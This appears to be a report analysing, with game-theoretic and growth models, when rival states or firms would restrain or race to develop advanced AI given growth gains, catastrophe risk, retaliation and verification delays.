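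Jones sets annual growth, g, at 10% and the annual risk of extinction, δ, at 1%, and says the risk figure is made up. Society should then stop once the value of a year of life has risen from six years of consumption to ten. Under log utility, that takes 40 years, during which consumption grows 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. For comparison, US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2% chance of extinction.

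Gamma has this effect because it determines how fast the value of life rises with wealth. When γ is 2, a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption, so a modest rise in c increases that value from six to ten. Under log utility, a year of life is worth 6 + ln c, which rises very slowly with c.

If δ is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio g/δ is 5. A year of life is worth more than that, so society should not use the AI at all, whatever γ is. Using it for even one year is worthwhile only if each percentage point of annual extinction risk brings more than six points of growth. Beyond that threshold, γ determines how long to keep using the AI, so it matters only for valuing very large gains.

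### The premium that pays for a given risk

The following conversion is this report's own illustration, and it compares end-state incomes only. A state adopts alone for 20 years and grows faster by g a year than it would under mutual restraint, which leaves its income e^(20g) times as high. S is the probability that everyone survives. Under log utility, adopting alone beats mutual restraint if

S(6 + 20g) > 6.

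With a γ of 2, the condition is S(7 − e^(−20g)) > 6.

| Chance of catastrophe | Premium needed, log utility | Premium needed, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 points a year | 0.3 points a year |
| 5% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 14% | 4.9 | 18.8 |
| one third | 15 | no premium is enough |

For small risks, the choice of utility function hardly matters. Each 1% chance of catastrophe cancels out roughly a third of a percentage point of extra annual growth. US output per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, so growth would have to more than double to justify a 10% risk, even under log utility.

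With a γ of 2, no growth rate compensates for a risk above one in seven, because extra income can raise utility from 6 to 7 at most and a catastrophe reduces it to zero. Defection is therefore much harder to justify than under log utility. A growth premium of 10 points a year would justify a 25% risk under log utility but less than 13% if γ is 2.

In this conversion, k1 also depends on the premium, because a richer state has more to lose. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is one in three. If the state valued what it might lose at today's living standards, k1 would be 2 and a premium of 10 points a year would tempt it. If it also counts the new wealth that a catastrophe would destroy, k1 rises to 3 and the state needs a premium of 15 points.

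The table still makes adoption look too attractive, because it leaves out the ordinary growth that people would enjoy without AI. Jones's second version includes this growth and has society choose once between growing at 2% a year forever and growing faster with a single, immediate risk of extinction. With a γ of 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1%, half of one in seven, because people would become rich without AI anyway. Growth of 10% a year would justify a risk of 4.9% if γ is 2, 1.9% if γ is 3, and 35% if utility is close to logarithmic.

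### Who is weighing the risk, and what else they might gain

In Jones's model, the tolerable risk is much higher if AI also helps people live longer. Suppose AI halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. With a γ of 2 and growth of 10%, the tolerable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does, and a society that gains them is trading one risk of death against another.

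Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the tolerable risk, depending on whether AI also lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the added weight lowers the tolerable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises it from about 30% to above 90%, because future people would live longer too. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only the interests of people who already exist, yet still finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Anyone who expects AI to defeat ageing therefore has a motive to defect that income forecasts do not capture. The motive is weaker if restraint means a short delay, which harms only the people who die while waiting.

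Other considerations make people more cautious than Jones's calculation implies. The calculation treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. The physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, did not reason this way when colleagues worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, even though he was in the middle of a world war against a rival who might build the bomb first. Polborn (2025) recounts in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that Compton at first thought Nazi rule preferable to any chance of ending humanity, and later set the limit at about three in a million. By the log-utility conversion above, a risk of that size would be worth taking for less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point of extra annual growth.

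Jones points out that poorer societies have more reason to gamble because extra consumption benefits them more. If γ is 2 and people in a country consume half as much as Americans, a year of life there is worth only 2.5 years of local consumption. Under the same 20-year conversion, that country would accept a 10% risk for a premium of about 1.6 points a year, while the United States would need 5.5 points. Two rivals with the same technology, forecasts and attitude to risk could therefore have different best responses to mutual restraint.

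Companies may accept even more risk. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care about expected profits, which a disaster would end for both. Each firm compares the rate at which advancing further would increase its profits with the probability of disaster over the same period. If the growth rate is higher, the firm continues whatever its rival does. If it is lower, the firm prefers to stop, but only if its rival stops too. A firm whose profits would grow by 5% a year would tolerate an annual risk of nearly 5%, whereas Jones's society would tolerate less than 1% for the same growth in consumption. If a government leaves the pace of development to companies, they may defect at about a sixth of the growth premium that would tempt the public.

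### A race for first place

None of these calculations covers two sides competing to be first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the race model that much later work builds on. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise it causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. If it causes a disaster, everyone gets 0.

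Suppose everyone knows that the leader is ahead by Δ. The runner-up can overtake only by choosing a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, which gives it an expected payoff of s − Δ. If it accepts defeat it gets s(1 − e). These are equal when

s = Δ/e,

so the leader cannot be any safer than this without inviting the runner-up to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's AI has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can afford to be completely safe.

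Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and so does better information. When two teams have the highest enmity and each is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The chance rises to 67% if both teams know both capabilities, because a team that knows it is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

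The growth rate enters implicitly through enmity, e, which is the gap in payoff between finishing first and second, divided by the gap between finishing first and suffering a disaster. Faster growth could widen either gap. If it mostly enriches the winner, enmity rises and the race becomes more dangerous. If it enriches both sides, they have more to lose from a disaster and less to gain from beating each other.

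### Currie's cautious racers

In a draft bachelor's thesis, *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, Currie (2026) puts Jones's growing economy into this race and finds that faster growth makes the racers more careful. Each team chooses how much AI to use. Each unit of use raises consumption by a proportion g and adds to the danger at a rate σ, as a year of AI use does in Jones's model. The team with the highest total of initial capability and AI use wins, and the loser receives a fraction 1 − b of the winner's consumption.

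The leader would like to use the amount that is best for society. If the runner-up would respond by overtaking, the leader instead uses just enough to make overtaking not worth the danger. Under log utility, Currie derives the stopping point

v(c) = −ln(1 − b) / (1 − e^(−σΔ)),

where v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. The numerator is what the runner-up would gain by finishing first. The denominator is the extra chance of catastrophe from the AI use needed to close the gap Δ.

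Suppose the growth rate is 10% and the danger is 1% per unit, as in Jones's example, and the loser gets 30% less than the winner. Currie bases this rather mild penalty on the aftermath of the Second World War, since Japan's income per person was about 77% of that of the United States by 1980. With a lead of 1.8 units, the teams continue until a year of life is worth about 20 years of consumption, compared with ten for Jones's society. Consumption grows a millionfold, but the chance of survival is 25%, compared with 67% under a single planner. (The draft misprints these figures as 0.25% and 0.67%.) Expected utility is 4.9, below the 6 both teams would have had without AI.

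The growth rate does not appear in the teams' stopping condition. Faster growth makes the teams rich enough to stop after using less AI, so they take less risk. A planner takes more risk when growth is faster, because each unit of risk yields more income.

Currie's condition omits one benefit of overtaking, the economic growth from the additional AI use. The table shows the chance of survival at three growth rates under Currie's other assumptions. The last column is this report's own correction for the omitted growth.

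| Growth per unit of AI use | Planner | Race, Currie's condition | Race, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 6% | 2% |
| 10% | 67% | 25% | 9% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 18% |

With the correction, the race is far more dangerous, and at 20% growth the racers no longer do as well as the planner. But faster growth still improves the racers' chances, which was the surprising result.

Greater danger can have a similar effect. Under Currie's condition, doubling the danger of each unit in the 10% case raises the chance of survival from 25% to 44%, because the runner-up gives up sooner. This works only if both teams know how dangerous the technology is. Currie also finds that a runner-up that starts out poorer races harder, because it has more use for the income. In extreme cases, a larger lead then makes the outcome less safe.

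Currie doubts that the wealth effect would decide a real race, and expects rising danger to deter racing more than falling interest in the prize would. Currie remarks that a promise of enough GDP for everyone is unlikely to persuade China not to race.

### Prizes that make rivals reckless

Polborn assumes a prize that only the winner receives and gets the opposite result. Players choose how far to loosen restrictions on a technology. They know that loosening them beyond some point will destroy everyone, but they don't know where that point is. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win. Winning is worth π, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1 to every player.

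With two players, mutual restraint at a given level can hold only if loosening the restrictions by another 1% would reduce the chance of survival by at least απ/(4 + 2π) per cent, where α measures how decisive a technological advantage is and π is the size of the prize relative to the loss from catastrophe. If α is 1 and the prize is a tenth as large as the loss, this threshold is about 0.02%. It rises to 0.17% if the prize and the loss are equal, so the players will take greater risks for a larger prize. When α is 1, the threshold can never exceed 0.5%, because a catastrophe also destroys the prize, but it has no upper limit as α increases. Polborn shows that if a small advantage is almost certain to decide the contest, the players will abandon restraint altogether even for a trivial prize.

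In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Polborn, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda later studied how the number of competitors affects the race. Above a critical market size, firms race for an AGI even though its expected value is negative. "Market size" here appears to mean the number of firms, not the money they could earn. As more firms divide a fixed pool of resources, each spends a larger share on speed and a smaller share on safety. Dziuda explains in a 2026 UChicago Harris article that a firm keeps racing because a catastrophe would affect it whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

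The critical size also determines whether better-funded firms are safer. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical size, where AGI is still worth having, they can also reduce the danger because firms spend part of the money on safety, but above it they increase the danger. In Polborn's earlier model, the effect of competition is different, and two rivals are more reckless than a larger group as long as the prize is small compared with the loss from catastrophe. An extra player in that model makes it less likely that a little more recklessness will decide the winner, and firms don't divide a fixed pool of resources.

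Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two motives for racing, the contest for the prize and each lab's neglect of the danger it imposes on others. In one scenario, three racing labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff would extend this to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%. The contest accounts for 65% of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which the motives can be removed. If the risk from racing is 25% instead of 75%, the contest accounts for 44%. Both shares depend on how fast labs are assumed to race, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that they choose that speed.

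### What the runner-up receives

Currie's racers and the firms in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* can both end up worse off than if nobody had raced. Currie's racers have a reason to stop once they become so rich that they no longer care much about the difference between first and second place. The firms have no comparable reason, because they see enormous value in being first and expect the danger to continue if they withdraw. Adding more firms increases the pressure to move fast without making the loser any richer.

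The diminishing value of income only partly explains Currie's result. The next table, also this report's own illustration, gives the largest extra risk of catastrophe a state would accept to finish first instead of second. In two columns, the runner-up gets 70% of the winner's income, as in Currie's example. In the others, the runner-up stays at today's income while the winner grows rich.

| Winner's income relative to today | Runner-up gets 70%, log utility | Runner-up gets 70%, γ = 2 | Runner-up stays at today's income, log utility | Runner-up stays at today's income, γ = 2 |
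|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.3% | 3.3% | 10% | 7.7% |
| 10 times | 4.3% | 0.6% | 28% | 13% |
| 55 times | 3.6% | 0.1% | 40% | 14% |

A larger prize makes both states more cautious when the runner-up shares in the growth, but more reckless when it does not. The second result holds under either utility function, although a γ of 2 limits how much risk the states will take.

A forecast of fast growth can therefore support either conclusion unless it specifies who would receive the income. Tan proposes sharing the prize to reduce the incentive to deploy first. Gan finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they published every advance immediately, so that none could get ahead. Either arrangement would have to convince the side that expected to lose. A state that thinks its rival would use superintelligence to conquer it will not be reassured by the prospect of receiving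 70% of the winner's income.

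## When restraint must be renewed year after year

States that agree to hold back AI must renew that choice every year, and a state that breaks the agreement one year may face retaliation the next. The threat of retaliation can sustain restraint even when the growth premium from AI makes defection the better choice in a single round. The threat deters less as the premium rises, and it does not deter at all if a defector can gain a lead that its rival can never undo.

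### Retaliation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Suppose two states play the same prisoner's dilemma every year, with no known end. Each restrains for as long as the other has always restrained, but adopts AI permanently after any defection. Game theorists call this strategy a *grim trigger*. A defector gets the payoff for adopting alone for one year and the payoff for mutual adoption in every later year. If δ (delta) is how much next year's payoff counts compared with this year's, defecting does not pay as long as

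δ ≥ (adopting alone − mutual restraint) / (adopting alone − mutual adoption).

The numerator is what a state gains by cheating for a year, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once its rival retaliates. The table applies this condition to the illustrative model, with shared risk costs of 3 and 4, a rivalry weight of 0.5 and mutual restraint worth 0. The payoffs are now yearly amounts.

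| Premium G | Adopting alone | Mutual adoption | Lowest δ, retaliation after one year | Lowest δ, retaliation after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | −2 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2 | −1.5 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 3 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 7 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A higher premium makes cheating more tempting and the punishment milder, since a state still gets the growth from its own AI after the other retaliates. At a premium of 8, mutual adoption is as good as mutual restraint, so retaliation leaves the defector no worse off than if both states had kept to restraint.

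The weight δ reflects both a government's patience and its confidence that the agreement will last. If a government discounts next year's payoffs by 5% and sees a 25% chance that the agreement will collapse for some unrelated reason, its δ is about 0.71, which is enough to sustain restraint at a premium of 5 but not 6.

Rivalry helps states keep an agreement when restraint must be renewed each year, whereas in a single round it only gives them more reason to want one. If the rivalry weight rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the lowest δ that sustains restraint at a premium of 7 falls from 0.89 to 0.55. Bitter rivals gain little when both adopt, so they have more to fear from retaliation.

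The threat fails if both sides know when the game will end, as Abraham and colleagues point out. In the last year there is no future restraint to lose, so both defect. Since both expect this, neither has anything to lose by defecting the year before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first year. A pause with a fixed end date is vulnerable to this problem. Lasting abstention and a pause that ends only when AI is safe both avoid it, because nobody knows which year will be the last.

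### How far ahead a defector gets before its rival responds

The rival cannot retaliate until it notices the defection. If that takes two years, the defector adopts AI alone during that time, and restraint then requires more patience, as the last column of the table shows.

The delay also lets the defector build a lead. If its economy grows g a year faster than its rival's, its output relative to the rival's rises by a factor of e^(g × lag) before the rival responds.

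| Extra growth | Lead after 6 months | Lead after 1 year | Lead after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points a year | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| 10 points a year | 5% | 11% | 22% |
| 30 points a year | 16% | 35% | 82% |

Inspections that take two years to uncover cheating might be good enough if adopting AI adds 3 percentage points to annual growth, since the defector would gain a lead of about 6%. If adopting AI adds 30 points, inspectors would have to uncover cheating within about ten weeks to keep the lead that small.

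*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on building controls into AI chips, uses a similar test to compare agreements. In its model, a defection restarts the race, and both sides lose the safety that the agreement gave them. The most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest increase in its chance of winning that race.

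### A pause that becomes harder to police

The time available to respond can shrink even while both states comply. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up. The follower makes most of its early progress by copying the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes.

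However, both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, and Gan assumes it doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore moves faster. After one year of compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years, in 5.7 months, even though neither country's AI has advanced during the pause.

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. In Gan's main example, cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance is worth 3.2, and an open race is worth 1. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating because it lowers the expected payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as from cooperating. But as the time to respond shrinks, achieving that 32% requires more monitoring. After 18.9 months, the monitoring would cost each country more than it gains by cooperating instead of racing. Halving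 the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

The agreement ends sooner if computing power grows faster. If computing power doubles every three months, the agreement lasts only 10.9 months. More evenly matched rivals also have less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, which is too fast for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. Freezing the stock of chips would remove the time limit, but the two countries would give up more growth.

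Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader, even briefly. In the example, a leader that paused for the full 36 months would fall behind but would still be the first to develop AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If only reaching that milestone first mattered, the follower would have less reason to cheat.

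Extreme danger can make a threat to retaliate less credible. Gan also considers a case in which a race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the follower advance than restart its own programme. Its threat to retaliate becomes credible only after 6.1 months, when safety research has made a race survivable enough, and the agreement can last only until month 10.4. A grim trigger relies on each state preferring to adopt once its rival has, which is not the case in a game of chicken.

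### Leads that retaliation cannot undo

If both states grow at the same rate after retaliation begins, the defector keeps its percentage lead. In the illustrative model with a premium of 5, if this lead is worth an extra 1 unit a year to the defector, the lowest δ that sustains restraint rises from 0.57 to 0.8. If the lead is worth 1.5 units a year, the defector does as well under retaliation as under mutual restraint, and no amount of patience will stop it from defecting.

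A lead might even widen. Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI and economic growth, argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that AI able to do all mental and physical work would let countries turn output into more labour, which would produce more output. Growth would then become *superexponential*, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising. The larger economy would grow faster and extend its lead, whereas countries growing at the same constant rate keep the same relative sizes.

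In Davidson's simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Suppose one economy starts out growing at 10% a year and a rival is 20% larger, so the rival starts out growing at 12%. After five years the larger economy is 1.5 times the size of the smaller one, and after eight years it is six times the size. By then the larger economy is growing at 300% a year, so the result depends on growth accelerating far beyond anything in history. Davidson thinks physical infrastructure might eventually double within weeks, but notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

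The first difficulty for this argument is trade. Countries that trade with one another grow as a bloc, so one country could outgrow the rest only if it started with more than half of world output. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could plausibly take it above half, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already exceed half. Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone, but a country growing fast enough could quickly recover the loss.

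Davidson gives more weight to the spread of technology. Rivals can copy what the leading country has to invent. Its companies would also have strong reasons to sell AI services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. American AI might design robots that German factories build, which would leave the machines and much of the know-how in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

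A defector that wanted a permanent lead would have to give up some of its own growth to keep its technology from rivals. Retaliation is therefore a better deterrent if the gains come from ordinary commerce than if a government keeps the technology to itself. A temporary lead could still become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, and a country that captured most of the rest would stay ahead even after its rivals had copied all its technology.

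Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. A state that expected its rival to outgrow it could sabotage or attack the rival's data centres. This threat could deter a defector even if the lead were otherwise irreversible, but only if the defector believed its rival would risk war. It would also give both sides a reason to strike early. Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

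### What countries earn before AGI arrives

In a grim-trigger game every year is the same, but the arrival of AGI would end the race. Abraham and colleagues therefore extend their one-shot model to a series of rounds. In each round, the two countries choose a baseline or accelerated pace, and there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive. While they wait, they earn interim returns from ordinary AI:

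- *C* for each country if both keep to the baseline pace.
- *D* for each if both accelerate.
- *F* for a country that accelerates alone.

As before, A and B are the payoffs for finishing first and second, x is the chance that a baseline country beats an accelerating rival, and c is the shared risk cost. If both countries follow a grim trigger, restraint holds when

c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

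The left side is what a defector loses when both countries accelerate in every round after it defects, and the right side is what it gains in the one round when it accelerates alone.

In the earlier example, accelerating alone improves a country's prospects by 12 and the harm from the shared risk is 10, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI instead has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and interim returns are the same at either pace, a country that defects has only a 10% chance of profiting from its head start before its rival retaliates. The head start is then worth 1.2, but the defector still bears the full harm of 10, so restraint holds easily.

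Restraint becomes less stable as AGI gets closer. With these numbers, it fails if AGI has more than an 83% chance of arriving before the rival can respond. Slow detection has the same effect, because it also makes the race more likely to end before retaliation begins.

Interim returns can matter just as much. Suppose an accelerating country earns 1 unit more per round than it would if both held back, whether or not its rival accelerates too. That unit is 1% of the value of first place. On average, nine rounds pass before AGI arrives, so two accelerating countries each earn 9 extra units. This gain offsets nearly all of the loss from risk, so restraint fails.

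Abraham and colleagues emphasise the opposite case, showing that restraint is stable if AGI is distant enough, as long as countries earn more when both keep to the baseline pace than when both accelerate. They do not estimate earnings at either pace. If faster AI development raises incomes before AGI arrives, a distant AGI makes restraint harder to sustain, because countries forgo that extra income over more rounds.

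The model also assumes that AGI is equally likely to arrive in a given round at either pace. If acceleration brought AGI sooner, a defector would be more likely to finish before its rival could retaliate.

Repeating the choice does not always help, and in Root's model it makes mutual sabotage more likely. This could happen if a setback in one round left a country weaker in the next, since each side would then gain more by damaging the other early. The two countries in the model would grow fastest by cooperating, but they may still sabotage each other, so a forecast that cooperation would make both richer is not enough to show that they will cooperate.

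### A rival that is already racing

Retaliation is of little use if the rival has already defected. Tan assumes it has, so the shared cost of catastrophe cancels out of the choice between leading and following. Abraham and colleagues instead ask whether a country should accelerate when its rival might hold back. In their model, this cost also cancels out if the rival accelerates, because the danger is then present whatever the country does, so the cost affects the choice only if the rival holds back. The two models are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on whether the rival can still be persuaded to stop.

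The cancellation also requires the rival to deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment. But Tan assumes elsewhere in the model that AGI becomes safer with more research time. If one player delays deployment by waiting, the eventual system will be safer, and a player who follows will face a smaller expected loss from catastrophe than one who leads.

The next table illustrates this with the earlier example, in which deployment costs 10 and AGI currently has a 50% chance of being safe. It assumes that each year of research removes about a tenth of the remaining danger. Each figure is the smallest prize for which a player would rather deploy now than wait and let its rival deploy later.

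| If the player waits, its rival deploys | Catastrophe costs each player 100 | Catastrophe costs each player 200 |
|---|---|---|
| immediately | 20 | 20 |
| in one year | 30 | 39 |
| in ten years | 83 | 146 |
| never | 120 | 220 |

The first row shows Tan's result, where making a catastrophe twice as bad changes nothing. In every other row, a worse catastrophe makes the player more willing to wait. The player needs to believe only that waiting will buy time and that someone will use the time to make AGI safer, even if its rival won't abstain forever.

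Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that holds its fire can expect to survive because its rival is expected to wait too, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. With the numbers in the table, Tan's formula for a nuclear first strike gives 120 and 220, the same as the last row.

Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race, because it would only make players expect a worse catastrophe. That follows if the rival is about to deploy. But if the rival would otherwise take ten years, a warning that doubled the expected loss would raise the necessary prize from 83 to 146.

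Tan accepts that good monitoring would change the result. A leader that knew its rival could not deploy for a long time would have no reason to rush. But monitoring could cause a rush near the end of the race, because a lagging state that saw its rival about to finish might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan therefore suggests combining verification with an agreement to share the prize.

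### When a laggard gambles

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, study when a lagging state would use a technology before learning how to make it safe. They find that the lagging state takes this risk if the two sides are highly adversarial and it is close enough behind to have a real chance of winning. If the rivalry is moderate or the lagging state is not very capable, it waits unless it catches up.

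Suppose, for example, that the laggard's loss would be 100 in a disaster and 60 if it lost the race, which is certain if it waits. Deploying early gives it a 30% chance of winning, a 15% chance of causing a disaster, and a 55% chance of losing the race anyway. Its expected loss is 48 if it deploys early and 60 if it waits, so it deploys early.

With only a 5% chance of winning, the laggard would have an expected loss of 63 from gambling, so it would wait. It would also wait if losing the race meant a loss of only 20, because its expected loss from gambling would then be 26. If the laggard caught up and had an even chance of winning without the gamble, its expected loss would be 30 if it waited and 31.5 if it gambled, so it would again wait. In a bitter rivalry, helping a capable laggard catch up can therefore make the race safer.

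Stafford and colleagues find that when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can partly or wholly backfire, because states become more willing to use them. A pause that allows safety research could therefore end early if one side decides that AI is safe enough to be worth the remaining risk.

The growth premium affects the laggard's choice by changing the size of the lead. A state that discovers the defection when its rival is 6% ahead may still be close enough to win by cutting corners. If the rival is 82% ahead, the state may have no realistic chance of winning and give up. Faster growth could make a reckless response less likely, but would also give the defector less reason to fear any response.

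## How uncertainty about growth affects willingness to restrain

In the models so far, each government knows its growth premium. Real governments have to guess, and forecasts differ widely. This uncertainty can strengthen restraint or destroy it. Two governments may share uncertainty about growth, or each may be unsure what the other believes. They may also not know which of them is ahead, and they may expect to learn more by waiting.

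### When both governments share the same doubt

Suppose both governments think that adopting alone would add either 1 or 9 percentage points a year to growth for 20 years, with equal probability. Income would end up either 1.2 or 6 times as high as under mutual restraint, an average of 3.6 times. If they were sure the gain would be 5 points a year, income would be only 2.7 times as high. Uncertainty about the growth rate raises expected income because, with compounding, 4 extra points of growth raise final income by more than 4 fewer points lower it.

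Whether this makes adoption more tempting depends on what the government wants the income for. The table uses the same 20-year conversion as before.

| What the government values | Certain premium worth as much as the gamble | Largest acceptable risk, certain 5 points | Largest acceptable risk, 1 or 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output itself | 6.5 points | 63% | 72% |
| Living standards, log utility | 5 points | 14% | 14% |
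| Living standards, γ = 2 | 3.5 points | 9.5% | 7.8% |

With log utility, uncertainty about growth makes no difference to willingness to restrain. If γ is 2, the government treats the uncertain growth premium like a certain one of 3.5 points, so uncertainty favours restraint. A government that values output itself, perhaps as a source of military power, would find the uncertain premium more attractive than the certain one.

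The gap is wider for lopsided forecasts. A 10% chance of 30 extra points a year and a 90% chance of 1 point would raise average income 41-fold. Under log utility, this gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed premium of 3.9 points. With a γ of 2, it is worth only 1.5 points, because utility can never exceed 7 and a small chance of enormous wealth therefore adds little. A government can thus see explosive growth as a real possibility and still have little reason to defect.

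If both sides share the same uncertainty about how much growth AI will bring, that uncertainty changes how much the growth advantage from adopting AI is worth to them. It doesn't make either side more suspicious of the other, because each can infer the other's position from its own.

### A rival with a higher estimate

Governments may also disagree about the premium, and the higher estimate then matters more than the average. In the illustrative model, with k1 at 3 and k2 at 4, a state that puts the premium at 2.5 prefers mutual restraint but needs to be 75% sure that its rival will show restraint too. If it sees a 30% chance that the rival puts the premium above 3, it can be at most 70% sure, so it adopts. This can happen even if the rival has no hostile intentions and only expects more growth from AI. Polborn similarly finds that when the players know each other's preferences, the level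 of restraint that can hold depends only on the player who values winning most.

*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) calls this uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities "mistrust". In its basic model, each state is either a normal type that prefers peace if the other does or a bad type that always chooses conflict. Enough mistrust makes conflict the only equilibrium, even if both states are in fact normal.

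A much smaller amount of mistrust can have the same effect if states vary by degrees. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two states that each decide whether to build new weapons. Each knows its own cost of building, c, but not its rival's. A state that builds alone gains μ, and a state that holds back while its rival builds loses d. If p is the probability that the rival builds, a state builds when

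c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

A state whose cost is below μ builds whatever it expects its rival to do. Suppose that μ is 0.5, d is 12 and costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. Then 5% of possible rivals build regardless. A state that faces a 5% chance of an armed rival will build if its own cost is below about 1.1, which raises the share that builds to 11%. The higher chance of facing an armed rival leads more states to build, and the share rises to 17%, 25%, 34% and eventually 100%. Every state builds, although there is about a 90% chance that two rivals would both have preferred a world without the weapons.

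This happens for any positive μ if the distribution of costs meets what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. The condition requires that, for every cost c, d times the probability that a rival's cost is below c is at least c. It fails if states with low costs are rare enough. For example, if the probability of a cost below c were (c/10)², only 0.25% of rivals would build regardless, and the spiral would stop with about 0.28% building.

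Baliga and Sjöström point out that the hidden quantity could equally be a private benefit from arming. For AI, that might be how much a government needs growth, or how well its economy could use the technology. Whether restraint holds then depends largely on how many possible rivals are nearly tempted to defect. Fear of the few who would certainly defect leads these rivals to defect too, and fear of them in turn spreads defection to everyone else.

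The spiral also requires each state to be unsure of the other's cost. If everyone in the first example knew one state's cost, and it was above about 1.1, there would be an equilibrium in which only the 5% of rivals with an overriding motive built. A single government that could prove how little it stood to gain would therefore achieve much of what a treaty would.

### What talk can repair

Every state in this game wants its rival to disarm, so promises of restraint seem worthless. Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless find an equilibrium in which talk prevents almost all arms races, as long as states with an overriding motive to build are rare. Each state announces that it is a hawk or a dove:

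- States with high costs announce that they are doves, and mean it.
- States with very low costs also announce that they are doves, then build.
- States with fairly low costs announce that they are hawks.

If both states announce hawk, both hold back, because the announcements show that neither has an overriding motive to build. If one announces hawk and the other dove, both build. If both announce dove, both hold back unless one is lying. The fairly tough states announce hawk, accepting more arms races in return for knowing what their rival will do. The states that still announce dove then face few rivals who are nearly tempted to build, so the spiral cannot start.

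The equilibrium is delicate, and a sincere dove sometimes faces a player who is lying. In Baliga and Sjöström's example, Hitler signed the 1935 naval accord, which limited the German fleet to 35% of the British one, without intending to honor it.

A state with honest intentions can still provoke retaliation if its rival misreads the evidence. A surge in a country's growth might come from secret use of AI or from an ordinary boom. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that such errors do less lasting harm if both sides can see that one has occurred, because cooperation eventually resumes. If only one side knows what it saw, it retaliates against a rival that believes itself innocent, and the conflict can become permanent. Such conflicts can remain likely even as the chance of an error approaches zero. Growth statistics that both sides accept would therefore help, even if they gave no information about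 either government's intentions.

### Two estimates of the same premium

The premium also depends on how productive AI is, which is the same for everyone. Small errors in estimating this productivity can undermine restraint even if the two governments have identical aims.

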